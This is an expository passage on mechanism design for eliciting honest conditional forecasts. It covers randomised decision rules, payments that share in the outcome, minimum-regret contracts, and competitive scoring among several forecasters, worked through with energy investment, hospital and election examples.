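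Chen and Kash had already proved a version for a single forecaster. It allows an action to have zero probability at points where G has zero slope with respect to the forecast for that action. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives their theorem as a special case of a broader result about when people have an incentive to report truthfully.

### Randomness without rescaling

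Othman and Sandholm had already observed that small random deviations from the max rule do not remove the incentive to steer. Suppose the hospital follows the better forecast for 95% of its patients and does the opposite for the other 5%, but scores the forecaster with the ordinary quadratic rule. An honest forecaster expects a score of about 0.84. If it reports a 9% chance of survival with the treatment and 10% without, the hospital withholds the treatment from 95% of patients and the forecaster expects about 0.88. The outcomes of the 5% who still get the treatment reveal the lie and lower the forecaster's expected score, but by less than it gains from the others.

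More randomness removes the incentive for this particular lie once the hospital chooses the action with the worse forecast for about one patient in nine. But when two actions have similar chances of success, a small lie can reverse their order. As the difference between the chances shrinks, the gain from such a lie shrinks in proportion to it, while the penalty shrinks with its square. So as long as the hospital follows the better forecast more than half the time, a forecaster can gain by lying about some pairs of actions.

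Even without rescaling, a payment that rewards success can give a single forecaster a strict incentive to be honest. Under Othman and Sandholm's own payment, the forecaster already wants the company to choose the better technology, and a 5% chance that the company chooses the other one gives the forecaster some reason to be accurate about both. That reason is weak, because reporting 1/10 for wind instead of 2/5 lowers expected pay by only 0.0045, a twentieth of the penalty under inverse-probability scoring.

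Chen and Kash show that randomness can also fail when forecasters report in turn and the company pays each for improving on the previous report. In their example, which uses their proportional rule, the current forecasts are 80% and 70%. The last forecaster agrees with both numbers but expects to earn the most by changing both to 75%, so the company can't tell which action is better. Inverse-probability scoring prevents this because the decision doesn't affect the expected value of either the new score or the previous one.

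*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports an online experiment in which a random rule brought little benefit. Participants knew how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, and traded alone against an automated market maker on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. The experimenters either always drew from the urn with the higher price or chose an urn at random, with the higher-priced one more likely. Prices favoured the worse urn about 22% of the time under both rules. Because of the added randomness, the experimenters drew from the worse urn 40.2% of the time under the random rule, compared with 21.8% under the other.

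The theory doesn't predict that randomness alone will make people honest. It also requires dividing the payment by the chance of drawing from the chosen urn. Teschner and colleagues present their result as contradicting the theory, but they describe a payment based on the colour of the ball drawn and mention no such division.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, did divide the scores by the probabilities, in a simulation that used learning programs instead of people. Each program received private information about two urns and adjusted its reports to earn higher scores. The programs quickly learned to report accurately when the decision was made at random and every option had some chance of being chosen. When the decision always followed the forecasts, they learned to manipulate it, although the decisions were often still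 surprisingly good.

### Carrying out a choice that looks bad

Suppose the lottery picks wind after the company has read the forecasts. The company already has the information it wanted and now believes that solar is 27 percentage points more likely than wind to make a profit, so it would gain by ignoring the lottery. A forecaster who expects this will assume that wind has no chance of being chosen, and so has no reason to give an honest forecast for wind.

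Chen and colleagues raised this objection to their own method. In their example, a project manager wants to hire the faster of two developers but must promise to accept some chance of hiring the slower one. They thought that nobody would believe this promise, and that decision markets would probably need a more credible design to be usable in practice.

The objection is stronger when the worse action does serious harm. If the hospital withheld the treatment from 5% of its patients at random, 350 more patients in every 10,000 would die. Withholding it from only 0.1% would reduce this to 7 in every 10,000, but the hospital might then owe the forecaster a payment of nearly 1,000 for a single patient. Hudson argues that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad actions, even with a small probability.

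Chen and colleagues point out that the forecasters don't need to know the decision rule in advance, because dividing the scores by the probabilities cancels them out, whatever they are. The company can read the final report before it chooses the probabilities, as long as the forecasters believe that it will keep them all above zero and divide the scores by them. This lets the company adjust the lottery to what it has learned, but it still has to accept the option it draws.

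The company must also know the exact probabilities, and Hudson notes that human decision makers may not. A manager who "nearly always" follows the forecasts doesn't know what number to divide the score by. Suppose the company divides as if it took the action with the lower forecast 5% of the time, but takes it only 1% of the time. If two actions have success chances of 30% and 20%, an honest forecaster expects a score of about 0.99. By reporting 19% for the better action, so that the company usually takes the other one, the forecaster can raise this to about 1.03. Rolling a twenty-sided die would fix the probability at exactly 5%.

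Rare actions also provide little evidence to learn from. Hudson points out that training a forecasting model this way takes more data as the probabilities shrink. In the energy example, a forecaster that had to learn from experience would need about 1,240 decisions before the standard error of its average score fell to 0.09, the amount by which reporting 1/10 for wind lowers that average. If the company chose wind only 1% of the time, the forecaster would need about 7,000. Subtracting 0.76 from each score reduces these numbers to about 27 and 120, but the number of decisions needed still grows roughly in inverse proportion to the chance of choosing wind.

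Some proposals keep forecasters uncertain about the decision without making the decision maker deliberately choose a bad action. Hudson shows that, with competing forecasters, the decision maker can randomise over acceptable actions only. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers people who report at the same time and can't see one another's reports. Under suitable conditions, each person thinks any decision is possible, so they have a strict incentive to be honest even if the decision maker follows a fixed rule with no lottery. The method fails with a single forecaster who knows the rule, because that forecaster can work out the decision from its own report.

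*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) still presents full support as the condition for strictly proper forecasts in decisions, but lists several ways to avoid the problem. One is to score the forecasts on a substitute outcome, or on something observed before the decision. The energy company might pay for forecasts of how small trial installations of both technologies will perform. It would see both results without a lottery, but those results would test the forecasts for the full investments only to the extent that the trials resembled the investments.

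## Paying the forecaster with a share of the result

The energy company needed a lottery because it wanted an honest forecast for each investment. If it only wants to know which investment to make and what to expect from it, it can ask for a recommendation and a forecast for that investment alone, and always follow the recommendation. Chen and colleagues suggest paying for the recommendation with a percentage of the profit.

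A fixed share pays the forecaster c·u(o), where c is a positive number and u(o) is the decision maker's utility from the outcome o. The forecaster expects to earn c times the decision maker's expected utility, so both rank the actions in the same order. If a profit is worth 1 and a loss 0, a 10% share is worth 0.067 on average when the company invests in solar and 0.04 when it invests in wind. The forecaster therefore recommends solar, regardless of how hard the result is to predict.

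However, a fixed share does not reward accuracy. After recommending solar, the forecaster earns the same whether it puts the chance of a profit at 2/3, 1/10 or 99%. A company deciding how much to borrow for the project would want to know which probability to believe.

### Selling shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer show how shares can also reveal what the forecaster expects. The decision maker sells shares at a rising price, and the forecaster buys until the next share costs more than the forecaster expects it to pay.

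Suppose each share pays $1 if the company's investment makes a profit. The first share costs 10 cents, the second 20 cents, and so on. A forecaster that recommends solar expects each share to pay about 67 cents, so it buys six and declines the seventh at 70 cents. It pays $2.10 for shares worth $4.00 on average, an expected gain of $1.90. The company can infer that the forecaster puts solar's chance of making a profit between 60% and 70%. If the forecaster had recommended wind, each share would have been worth only 40 cents on average and the forecaster's expected gain would have been 60 cents, so the forecaster still wants the company to choose the better investment.

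With smaller steps, the company can learn the exact figure. Let the price of the next sliver of a share be half the number of shares already bought, so that n shares cost n²/4 in total. A forecaster who expects utility v buys 2v shares and pays v² for them. It can simply report a number r and let the company work out the purchase, which gives the payment

2r·u(o) − r².

When utility is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this is Othman and Sandholm's payment, described earlier as an adjustment to the quadratic rule. With more than two outcomes, r is the reported expected utility.

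Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every payment that never rewards a bad recommendation amounts to a sale of this kind. With two outcomes, the number of shares is the slope of the truthful expected score G. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, this slope is −0.5 at a report of 25%, so the forecaster in effect owns minus half a share and would like the company to fail.

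The decision maker can choose any price schedule within a few limits. The price must not fall as the forecaster buys more, and it must be the same whichever action the forecaster recommends. The forecaster should also own some shares at every price. If the first share cost 50 cents, a forecaster who thought two investments had 40% and 20% chances of success would buy none and would have no reason to recommend the better one. Giving the forecaster one share at the start solves this.

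The method can also handle a decision maker with private information, which caused trouble in the product launch example because the manager knew whether the market was good or bad and the forecaster did not. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the forecaster recommends an action for each case, such as launching the new product in a good market and relaunching the old one in a bad market. The forecaster receives some shares that pay only if the market was good and others that pay only if it was bad. A share that pays $1 for a success in a good market is worth 40 cents if the forecaster recommends the new product for that case, and 30 cents if it recommends the old one. The company can also pay an ordinary proper score for a forecast of the market, because the forecaster can't influence the market. But the manager has to reveal the state of the market when the shares pay out.

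### Why the forecast stops at expected utility

A company may want to know more than the expected utility of its investment, such as the chance of bankruptcy. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment can strictly reward honesty about such details without sometimes rewarding a bad recommendation.

In the earlier example, the quadratic rule favoured a certain failure over a good action with several equally likely outcomes. This bias grows as the decision maker asks for more detail. With m such outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score for the good action is 1/m, so dividing its results into a hundred equally likely categories instead of two lowers the expected score from 1/2 to 1/100, while the certain failure still scores 1. If the decision maker adds one share to this score, the forecaster recommends the good action only if its expected utility exceeds that of the failure by more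 than 1 − 1/m.

Suppose two actions have the same expected utility, but an honest forecaster expects to earn more from one of them, perhaps because its outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster would then still recommend that action if the other were slightly better for the decision maker. To prevent this, G, the honest forecaster's expected pay, must be the same for all forecasts with the same expected utility. But G is convex, and where a convex function is flat, the tangent at one point also touches it at the others, so a forecaster can report any of these forecasts and expect the same pay.

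For example, suppose an investment is equally likely to earn nothing or $2 million. The forecaster reports instead that nothing, $1 million and $2 million are equally likely. Both forecasts have an average of $1 million, so the forecaster loses nothing by misreporting, and the company learns what to expect on average but not how risky the investment is. (A payment can still penalise a forecaster for declaring an outcome impossible if it then occurs.)

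If there are only two possible outcomes and they differ in value, the expected utility of the recommended action determines its chance of success, so the decision maker gets the whole forecast for that action.

### Which preferences a payment can serve

Chen and colleagues ask which decision makers can get their favourite action recommended. These decision makers have preferences over probability distributions, and the preferences need not follow expected utility. A payment is a *recommendation rule* if the forecaster earns the most, on average, only by recommending what the decision maker would choose with the same information.

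They prove that, when there are at least two actions, such a payment exists exactly when the preferences have a *convex weak utility representation*. This is a convex function V that gives one distribution a higher number than another whenever the decision maker strictly prefers the first. V must also have a tangent at every point, as in the earlier results on scoring rules. The decision maker builds the payment by using V as a truthful forecaster's expected score. The condition is necessary because the most a forecaster can expect to earn is always a convex function of its belief.

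Expected utility satisfies the condition because it is linear in the probabilities, and linear functions are convex. Average profit minus a penalty for its variance also satisfies it, because the variance of a mixture of two distributions is at least the weighted average of their variances.

A sports league that wants suspense doesn't satisfy this condition. The league prefers a match that each team has a 50% chance of winning to a match that either team is sure to win. Suppose the forecaster can recommend an even match, a certain home win or a certain away win. For any given report, the forecaster's expected pay from the even match is the average of its pay from the two certain ones. At least one of the certain matches therefore pays at least as much as the even match, so no payment scheme can make the forecaster strictly prefer to recommend the even match.

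The theorem also means that the forecaster never needs to recommend a lottery over actions, because under convex preferences a lottery is never better than the best action in it.

Chen and colleagues also describe *strictly proper* recommendation rules, which reward an accurate forecast of every outcome of the recommended action. They show that such a rule exists if V is strictly convex. This is compatible with Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit because it applies to different preferences. With three or more outcomes, no strictly convex function can represent expected utility, because it would have to be flat across forecasts with the same expected utility. With two outcomes, no two forecasts have the same expected utility, so a strictly convex function, such as the square of the chance of success, can rank actions correctly.

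A decision maker might have strictly convex preferences if it cared about predictability for its own sake. For example, it might add a tenth of the sum of the squared probabilities to its expected utility. This sum is larger when outcomes are more predictable. The forecaster's preference for predictable actions would then match the decision maker's own. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any other preferences allow strictly proper recommendation rules.

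### A small bonus for accuracy

A decision maker who cares only about expected utility can sometimes pay as if it also valued predictability. The payment from Boeken and colleagues described earlier, utility plus a small multiple of a proper score, does this:

u(o) + b·s(r, o).

Both u and s lie between 0 and 1, and b is the size of the bonus. If the best action's expected utility exceeds every other action's by more than b, the forecaster would lose more by recommending a worse action than it could gain from that action being easier to predict. It therefore recommends the best action and, if s is strictly proper, honestly forecasts all of that action's outcomes.

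Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and an expected utility of 0.5. Another action leads for certain to an outcome worth 0.25. The quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives an honest forecaster 0.55 on average for the first action and 1 for the second. With b = 0.2, the forecaster expects

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.61 from the best action, and

0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45 from the other.

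The forecaster recommends the best action. But if the certain outcome were worth 0.45, the forecaster would expect 0.65 from it and would recommend the worse action. The best action would then be better by only 0.05, which is not enough to outweigh a bonus of this size.

Boeken and colleagues suggest that a decision maker may know the gap is large when deciding whether to take a bold, high-stakes step, such as a risky operation or an ambitious marketing campaign. Even then, the decision maker has to know that the options differ greatly without knowing which is better. If the decision maker is wrong about the gap, the forecaster still never recommends an action whose expected utility is more than b below the best. A company that could tolerate a loss of 0.01 in expected utility could therefore set b to 0.01 without knowing anything about the gap.

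A small bonus gives only a weak incentive for accuracy. In the example with b = 0.2, a forecaster might claim that only five of the ten outcomes are possible, each with a 20% chance. This serious misreport would lower its expected pay by only 0.01. A decision maker who doesn't want to give away its whole utility can scale down the entire payment, but this also shrinks the reward for accuracy.

### Several forecasters with private information

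Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their results to several forecasters who each know something the others don't. In one of their schemes, each forecaster reports its own evidence and recommends an action for every combination of evidence the others might report. The decision maker looks up what each forecaster recommends given the evidence the others reported, takes the action that most of them recommend, and gives each forecaster shares according to its own price schedule. No forecaster can gain by lying if the others are honest.

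They also prove that the limits for one forecaster apply to any scheme of this kind, as long as each forecaster's evidence could imply anything about the actions, as far as the others know. So no forecaster may profit when the decision maker does badly. In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who thinks a price is too high can sell short and gain if the event doesn't happen. If the energy company let its forecasters sell shares short, a forecaster who had done so would gain by steering the company towards a bad investment. A forecaster with bad news about solar can still benefit honestly by recommending wind and owning shares in the better result.

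As a result, the company also cannot pay extra for information that changes its decision. Suppose the other forecasters' evidence makes solar look best, with a 60% chance of a profit, and Anna's evidence confirms this. If Ben were in her place, his evidence would show that solar's chance is only 10% and wind's is 60%. Anna's report would leave the decision unchanged, while Ben's would switch it from solar to wind and raise the chance of a profit from 10% to 60%. But the company has a 60% chance in either case, so the same price schedule gives Anna and Ben the same expected pay. A prediction market on solar would have paid Ben well for moving the price from 60% to 10%.

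The company can't reward Ben in this way because it won't build solar after his warning, so it will never test the warning. If untested warnings earned extra pay, a forecaster who gave solar a 60% chance and wind a 59% chance could profit by inventing one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's remedy is to decide how much each forecaster's information is worth before anyone knows what it is. The company could give more shares, or a larger fixed fee, to a forecaster whose kind of evidence often affects the choice. This encourages forecasters to seek useful evidence, but a forecaster whose evidence turns out to be useless still gets the same terms.

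The restrictions are looser when a forecaster cannot affect the decision. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one forecaster sometimes knows for certain which action is best. When it does, the decision maker follows its recommendation and pays it a share of the result. The decision maker then pays a second forecaster an ordinary quadratic score for predicting the outcome of that action. The second forecaster can't steer the decision towards an action with a more predictable outcome, so the decision maker gets both a good recommendation and a full forecast.

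### When the forecaster has to do research

If the forecaster knows its beliefs from the start, as assumed so far, the size of the share hardly matters. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020) that a trillionth of the profit would be enough in theory. The size does matter if the forecaster must first pay for research and the decision maker doesn't know how much that research costs.

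Suppose research would raise the company's expected profit by $1 million compared with deciding on existing knowledge, and the forecaster receives a share of this gain. With a 10% share, the forecaster does the research only if it costs less than $100,000. A larger share makes research more likely but leaves less of the gain for the company. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare each contract with an ideal in which the company orders the research itself whenever it is worthwhile and pays exactly what it costs. The company's *regret* is how much worse off it is than in this ideal.

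| Cost of research | Regret with a 10% share | Regret with a 50% share | Regret with a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| $110,000 | $890,000 | $390,000 | $790,000 |
| $300,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $510,000 | $490,000 | $490,000 | $390,000 |

A share of one half gives the smallest worst-case regret, which is half the value of the research. If the research is free, the company gives away half of its gain unnecessarily, and if the research costs just over half of its value, the forecaster doesn't do it. With n forecasters, the best contract gives each a share of 1/(n + 1), and the worst-case regret is n/(n + 1) of the value. For example, four forecasters would each receive 20%, and the regret could reach 80%.

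Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment other than these fixed shares has a larger worst-case regret, including payments that also reward accurate forecasts. With several forecasters, the guarantee covers only the equilibrium that is best for the company. If each piece of research is useless without the others, there may be another equilibrium in which no forecaster does any research.

These shares are so large because the company knows almost nothing about costs. If it knew that the research cost at most $40,000, a share of just over 4% would be enough. When the company knows more, the best contract may also treat identical forecasters differently. Suppose two forecasters can do the same research at the same cost, and the company needs either one piece of research or two. The best contract then gives one 40% and the other 20%, which lowers worst-case regret from 67% to 60%. Equal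 shares of a third would give the second forecaster more than it needs, because the company can rely on the first when one piece is enough.

In *Robust incentives for information acquisition*, Carroll (2019) reaches a similar result for a decision maker who knows some, but not all, of the expert's research options. The model assumes that the true state of the world becomes known afterwards and that the expert cannot be made to pay for losses. Under quite general conditions, the contract with the best guarantee limits the expert to some of the available decisions and pays in proportion to the value of the decision the expert picks.

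Costly research is also a reason to prefer a fixed share to a rising price schedule. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that only fixed shares secure an honest recommendation without sometimes making the forecaster prefer irrelevant research to relevant research. Suppose solar has a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind 2/5, and the company pays 2r·u(o) − r². One study would show whether solar's chance is really 53% or 80%, which are equally likely. Solar is the better investment either way, so this study can't change the decision. Another study has a one in ten chance of showing that wind's chance is 70%, in which case the company should switch. The first study raises the forecaster's expected pay by about 0.018 and the second by only 0.005, because the price schedule rewards a more precise estimate even when the choice stays the same. With a fixed share, the first study would not raise the forecaster's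 expected pay.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

A forecaster paid with a share of the result gains or loses money along with the decision maker. A forecaster who finds that every available project is likely to lose money would therefore want to withdraw, and one who cannot pay for losses cannot hold an ordinary share. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that these problems disappear if the decision maker can always decline every project at no cost.

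A dislike of risk can also distort the advice. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) shows this for the quadratic rule with a maximum payment of $100. An analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and reports that receives $93.75 if it succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% guarantees $75, which a cautious enough analyst prefers.

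With two outcomes, a forecaster paid a fixed share still recommends the right action. It receives more after a success than after a failure, so it prefers the action most likely to succeed, however cautious it is. But a cautious forecaster buys fewer shares from a rising price schedule than a risk-neutral one, so the company underestimates its expected utility.

With more than two outcomes, the recommendation can also be wrong. Suppose solar is certain to earn $100 million, while wind is equally likely to earn nothing or $240 million. A company that cares about average profit should choose wind. A consultant with a 1% share may prefer a certain $1 million to an even chance of $2.4 million, and so recommend solar.

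Liu and Saona show how to correct a scoring rule when the designer knows exactly how risk-averse the forecaster is, and a similar correction would work for shares. They also show that a designer without this knowledge has few options. With two outcomes, a rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion in their model either ignores the report or rewards only naming the more likely outcome, except when the forecaster reports complete certainty.

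### Whether the decision maker can measure its utility

Every payment in this section requires the decision maker to put a number on the result. The energy company might use its profit, but the choice is much less obvious for a hospital or a government. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) describes the known methods for a single forecaster as partial workarounds. That seems fair when the decision maker cannot measure what it wants, but a company that cares only about its average profit can get the best recommendation by paying the forecaster a share of the profit.

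With a fixed share, the decision maker can wait to see what happens, judge that one outcome and pay accordingly, without assigning a utility to every possible outcome in advance. This may be much easier than comparing long lists of probabilities for every action. With a rising price schedule, if the forecaster reports a full distribution, the decision maker must assign a utility to each outcome in the report to work out how many shares the forecaster has bought.

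The forecaster has no reason to protect anything the measure leaves out. Suppose a hospital pays its forecaster in proportion to the number of patients who survive for thirty days. One treatment keeps 80% of patients alive that long but leaves many of them permanently disabled. Another keeps 78% alive, and almost all of the survivors recover. The forecaster recommends the first treatment because its pay depends only on survival.

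Delay creates a similar problem. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) considers a consultant who must be paid years before a project's long-term profitability is known, so the contract can depend only on noisy early results. When the consultant cannot lose money, the cheapest contracts pay only if the early results agree with the report. Errors in the early figures distort a risk-neutral forecaster's recommendation if they favour one action, but need not if they are random. If solar earns $10 million in its first year and $100 million over its lifetime, while wind earns $4 million and $150 million, a share in the first year's profit leads the forecaster to recommend solar, the worse investment.

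The forecaster may also be able to influence the measurement, for example by writing a report that makes a mediocre result look like a success. *Beyond Self-Resolution* calculates how much this can weaken the incentive to be honest. Let L be the range of possible payments and ε the most by which the forecaster's own report can shift the probability of any set of assessments. The advantage of honest advice over the best lie then shrinks by at most 2Lε, and in the worst case by exactly that much. Half of the loss comes from the forecaster's influence over its own assessment, and half from pandering to an assessor who is already biased.

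If the highest and lowest possible payments differ by $1,000 and the report can shift the assessment by three percentage points, the loss is at most $60. Honest advice that would otherwise earn the forecaster $100 more than any lie is still the better choice, but an advantage of $50 might not be enough. Paying ten times as much doesn't help, because it also multiplies the possible loss by ten. If an assessor whom the forecaster can't influence settled a randomly chosen half of the payments, the possible loss would fall to $30.

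## Paying forecasters for beating one another

Paying a forecaster a share of the result creates the right incentives only if the decision maker can measure what it wants. Hudson proposes a payment that doesn't require this measurement. The decision maker asks at least two forecasters to predict the outcome of every action, takes one of the actions, and pays each forecaster for predicting that action's outcome more accurately than the others.

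### One score minus another

After action a leads to outcome o, forecaster i receives

s(rᵢₐ, o) − (the average of s(rⱼₐ, o) over the other forecasters j).

Here rᵢₐ is forecaster i's report for action a, and s is a strictly proper score that treats all outcomes alike, such as the quadratic rule. This payment rule is a *joint scoring rule* because each forecaster's pay depends on everyone's reports. The payments always add up to zero.

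The formula goes back to Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, by Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), extended it to forecasters who stake different amounts of money. The aim in both papers was to reward good forecasters without needing a sponsor. Hudson later showed that the same formula also removes a forecaster's interest in the decision.

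Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both believe that an action succeeds with probability p. Under the quadratic rule, Anna's own score averages 1 − p(1 − p) − (r_A − p)², and Ben's is the same with r_B in place of r_A. Subtracting one from the other leaves Anna with an expected payment of

(r_B − p)² − (r_A − p)².

The term p(1 − p) cancels. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it gave a single forecaster a reason to prefer predictable actions. An easily predicted action still raises Anna's score, but it raises Ben's by the same amount. If both are accurate, each has an expected payment of zero for every action.

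In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%, and a single forecaster paid by the quadratic rule earns more by reporting 20% for the better action than by reporting honestly. Suppose the decision maker instead asks two forecasters, Anna and Ben, and Ben reports honestly. The decision maker uses the higher of their two reports for each action and takes the action that looks better.

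| Anna's report for the better action | Anna's report for the worse action | Action taken | Anna's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | better | 0 |
| 20% | 25% | better | −0.09 |
| 50% | 60% | worse | −0.1225 |

If Anna understates her forecast for the better action, the choice stays the same because Ben still forecasts 50% for it. She can change the choice by overstating her forecast for the worse action, but the decision maker then scores her on that overstated forecast.

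Anna and Ben could also both report 20% for the better action. The decision maker would then take the worse one, their forecasts for it would both be accurate, and both would earn zero. But either of them could switch to 50%, get the better action chosen and take 0.09 from the other. These false reports are therefore not an *equilibrium*, a set of reports in which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own.

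### Why the best action wins in every equilibrium

Hudson proves that this holds for any number of actions and outcomes and for two or more forecasters, provided the forecasters all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the action it would choose if it knew those probabilities, and every forecast for that action is accurate. The payment and the decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper.

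The proof begins by showing that every forecaster's expected payment in equilibrium is exactly zero. A forecaster who reports honestly about every action can't expect less than zero, whatever the others report and whichever action the decision maker takes, because no report has a higher expected score than the truth. So in equilibrium every forecaster expects at least zero, and since the payments add up to zero, nobody can expect more.

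Suppose a forecaster's report makes an action look better than the best action really is. The decision maker then takes an action that at least one forecaster has overstated. Another forecaster can report truthfully on that action without changing the choice, because only the most favourable report counts. That forecaster would expect to earn more than zero, which cannot happen in equilibrium.

The remaining possibility is that someone understates the best action. Another forecaster could then report it truthfully. Since nobody has overstated any action, the decision maker would take the best one, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than zero, so nobody understates the best action either.

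The argument requires only that the decision maker can rank the reported distributions consistently, and it never uses a utility function. It therefore applies to the sports league that wants suspense, for which no payment to a single forecaster could work.

### What the rejected forecasts are worth

A forecaster earns nothing for being accurate about an action that the decision maker doesn't take. But competition still limits how wrong forecasts about that action can be, because a rival may be able to profit from the error by getting the decision maker to take the action.

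Suppose solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5, and Ben reports 1/10 for wind. Anna can report just over 2/3 for wind, so that the company builds it. Her forecast is then off by about 27 percentage points and Ben's by 30, so she expects to gain the difference between their squared errors, 0.09 − 0.071 = 0.019. Ben's report therefore can't be an equilibrium forecast, which for wind has to lie between about 13% and 67%.

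With a single forecaster paid by Othman and Sandholm's rule, the company could infer only that wind's chance was no higher than solar's. With competing forecasters, it also has a lower limit on wind's chance, though a loose one. The limits are tighter when the rejected action is nearly as good as the best one. Hudson notes that they also depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule punishes extreme errors more heavily, and here it would raise the lower limit to about 17%.

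### Other ways to combine the reports

Trusting the most favourable report for each action may be hard in practice. When two advisers disagree, few people would ignore the pessimist completely. In equilibrium the forecasters agree about the action taken, but the proof depends on what the decision maker would do if they disagreed.

Hudson shows that two other rules work. One picks a forecaster at random and takes the action that is best according to that forecaster's report, so any forecaster who corrects a shared error has some chance of getting the correction tested. The other averages the two reports for each action and takes the action with the best average. The averaging rule works for decision makers who maximise expected utility, and for some others, but only with two forecasters.

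The averaging rule can fail with three forecasters. Suppose one action succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and all three forecasters report 0% and 60%. The decision maker takes the second action, and everyone's forecast for it is correct. A forecaster who wanted to expose the error could raise the first action's average only to 33% and lower the second's only to 40%, so the decision maker would still take the second action. With only two forecasters, one could report 80% and 0%, which would bring the averages to 40% and 30%. The decision maker would then take the better action, and that forecaster would gain 0.64. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson proves that the averaging rule also works for larger groups if forecasters can form coalitions, since the others can then act together against a lie.

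A stronger rule makes it strictly optimal to forecast honestly about every action. If the forecasters disagree about any actions, the decision maker takes one of those. Otherwise, the decision maker takes the action with the best forecast. If a forecaster lied about wind, an honest rival's forecast would differ, the company would build wind, and the liar would lose. In equilibrium, all the forecasts are accurate, so the forecasters agree and the company builds solar without a lottery.

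This *disagreement-seeking* rule fails if the forecasts contain any noise. If Anna says 40% for wind and Ben says 40.1%, while both say 66.7% for solar, the company builds wind. With small errors in every forecast, the choice doesn't depend on what the company wants. The other rules are much less sensitive to noise, because a small error changes the decision only when two actions look nearly equally good.

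### Why the total has to be zero

Hudson also proves that if a symmetric payment (one that treats all outcomes alike) is quasi-strictly proper under some decision rule for any consistent preferences the decision maker might have, it must be each forecaster's own score minus the average score of the others. The decision maker may add an amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, such as a fixed fee.

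Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident, so someone has to build in the competition. The theorem doesn't cover asymmetric payments, such as a bonus for success, which can work with a single forecaster.

The fixed fee may be necessary in practice, because forecasters who share the same beliefs expect to earn nothing from the contest itself. Lambert and colleagues cite Milgrom and Stokey's theorem that fully rational people with the same starting beliefs would refuse to bet against one another, but note that real people often bet anyway.

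A fee persuades forecasters to take part but doesn't pay for research. If only Anna does the earlier study of whether solar's chance of a profit is 53% or 80%, she expects to beat Ben by about 0.018. If both do it, each bears the cost but expects to earn nothing extra. The proof also requires them to share the same beliefs, which they no longer do if only one does the study.

### Searching a long list of actions

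A list of actions detailed enough to remove the forecast's influence can be very long, but Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose the professor choosing lunch now has a thousand dishes to pick from at nearby restaurants. The professor splits the list in half and asks the forecasters how lunch will turn out if the final choice comes from the first half, and how it will turn out if it comes from the second. The professor keeps the half with the better forecast, splits it again and repeats. Ten rounds are enough to reach a single dish. The professor could also split the list by category, choosing a cuisine first, then a restaurant and then a dish.

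Early forecasts affect later ones, so it isn't obvious that forecasters will stay honest. Hudson's proof works backwards from the last round, which compares two single dishes. The main theorem applies there, and the professor picks the better dish. Each pair of dishes in the round before is therefore worth as much as the better dish in it, so the theorem applies again, and so on back to the first round. The proof requires payments with no fixed fee.

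Even one comparison can be enough. The professor first pays a forecaster an ordinary score for predicting which dish will win, then asks for two forecasts, one for choosing that dish and one for choosing anything else. Either method saves the professor effort, but the forecasters must still already know the best dish in each group. That may be reasonable to expect of a powerful AI system but not of a human consultant.

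### Randomising only over acceptable actions

If there is only one forecaster, a lottery that tests every forecast has to include even the worst actions. Hudson shows that when forecasters compete, the lottery can leave out any action the decision maker finds unacceptable.

Suppose three treatments have survival rates of 80%, 75% and 10%. The hospital decides to consider only treatments whose forecast is within ten points of the best, and to give the runner-up to 5% of patients, chosen by lottery. In equilibrium, the forecasts for the first two treatments are accurate, and the hospital never uses the third. The lottery lowers the overall survival rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

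The theorem assumes that the hospital trusts the most favourable report for each treatment, and it sets three conditions on the lottery:

- Raising the forecast for a treatment never takes away its chance of selection.
- Lowering the forecast for one treatment never rules out another.
- If a treatment stays excluded, changes in its forecast don't affect the chances of the others.

The hospital doesn't divide any score by a probability, so it doesn't need to know the exact chances and never owes an enormous payment. But the incentive is weak. With a 5% chance of using the second treatment, a forecast for it that is wrong by 30 percentage points costs the forecaster only 0.0045 on average. The hospital also gets no reliable figure for the third treatment, though it learns that the treatment isn't worth considering.

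### A second forecaster for a single forecast

Competition also helps when the decision maker wants one unconditional forecast and that forecast will change the outcome. Hudson considers an arrangement in which one forecaster publishes a forecast, then a second forecaster sees it and submits another, which stays secret until the outcome is known. Each receives its own score minus the other's.

In the election example, a published forecast of 80% makes the candidate's real chance 68%. The second forecaster reports 68%, so the first expects to lose (0.80 − 0.68)² = 0.0144. The first forecaster can avoid an expected loss only by publishing the fixed point, 60%. The expected loss equals the divergence that Boeken and colleagues proposed to charge, but with a second forecaster, one outcome is enough to calculate the payment.

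This arrangement still has the limits of the divergence penalty. The first forecaster has no reason to prefer the correct forecast that keeps the bank from failing, and in the intensive care unit it still does best to publish 70%. Hudson considers the arrangement second best to conditional forecasts.

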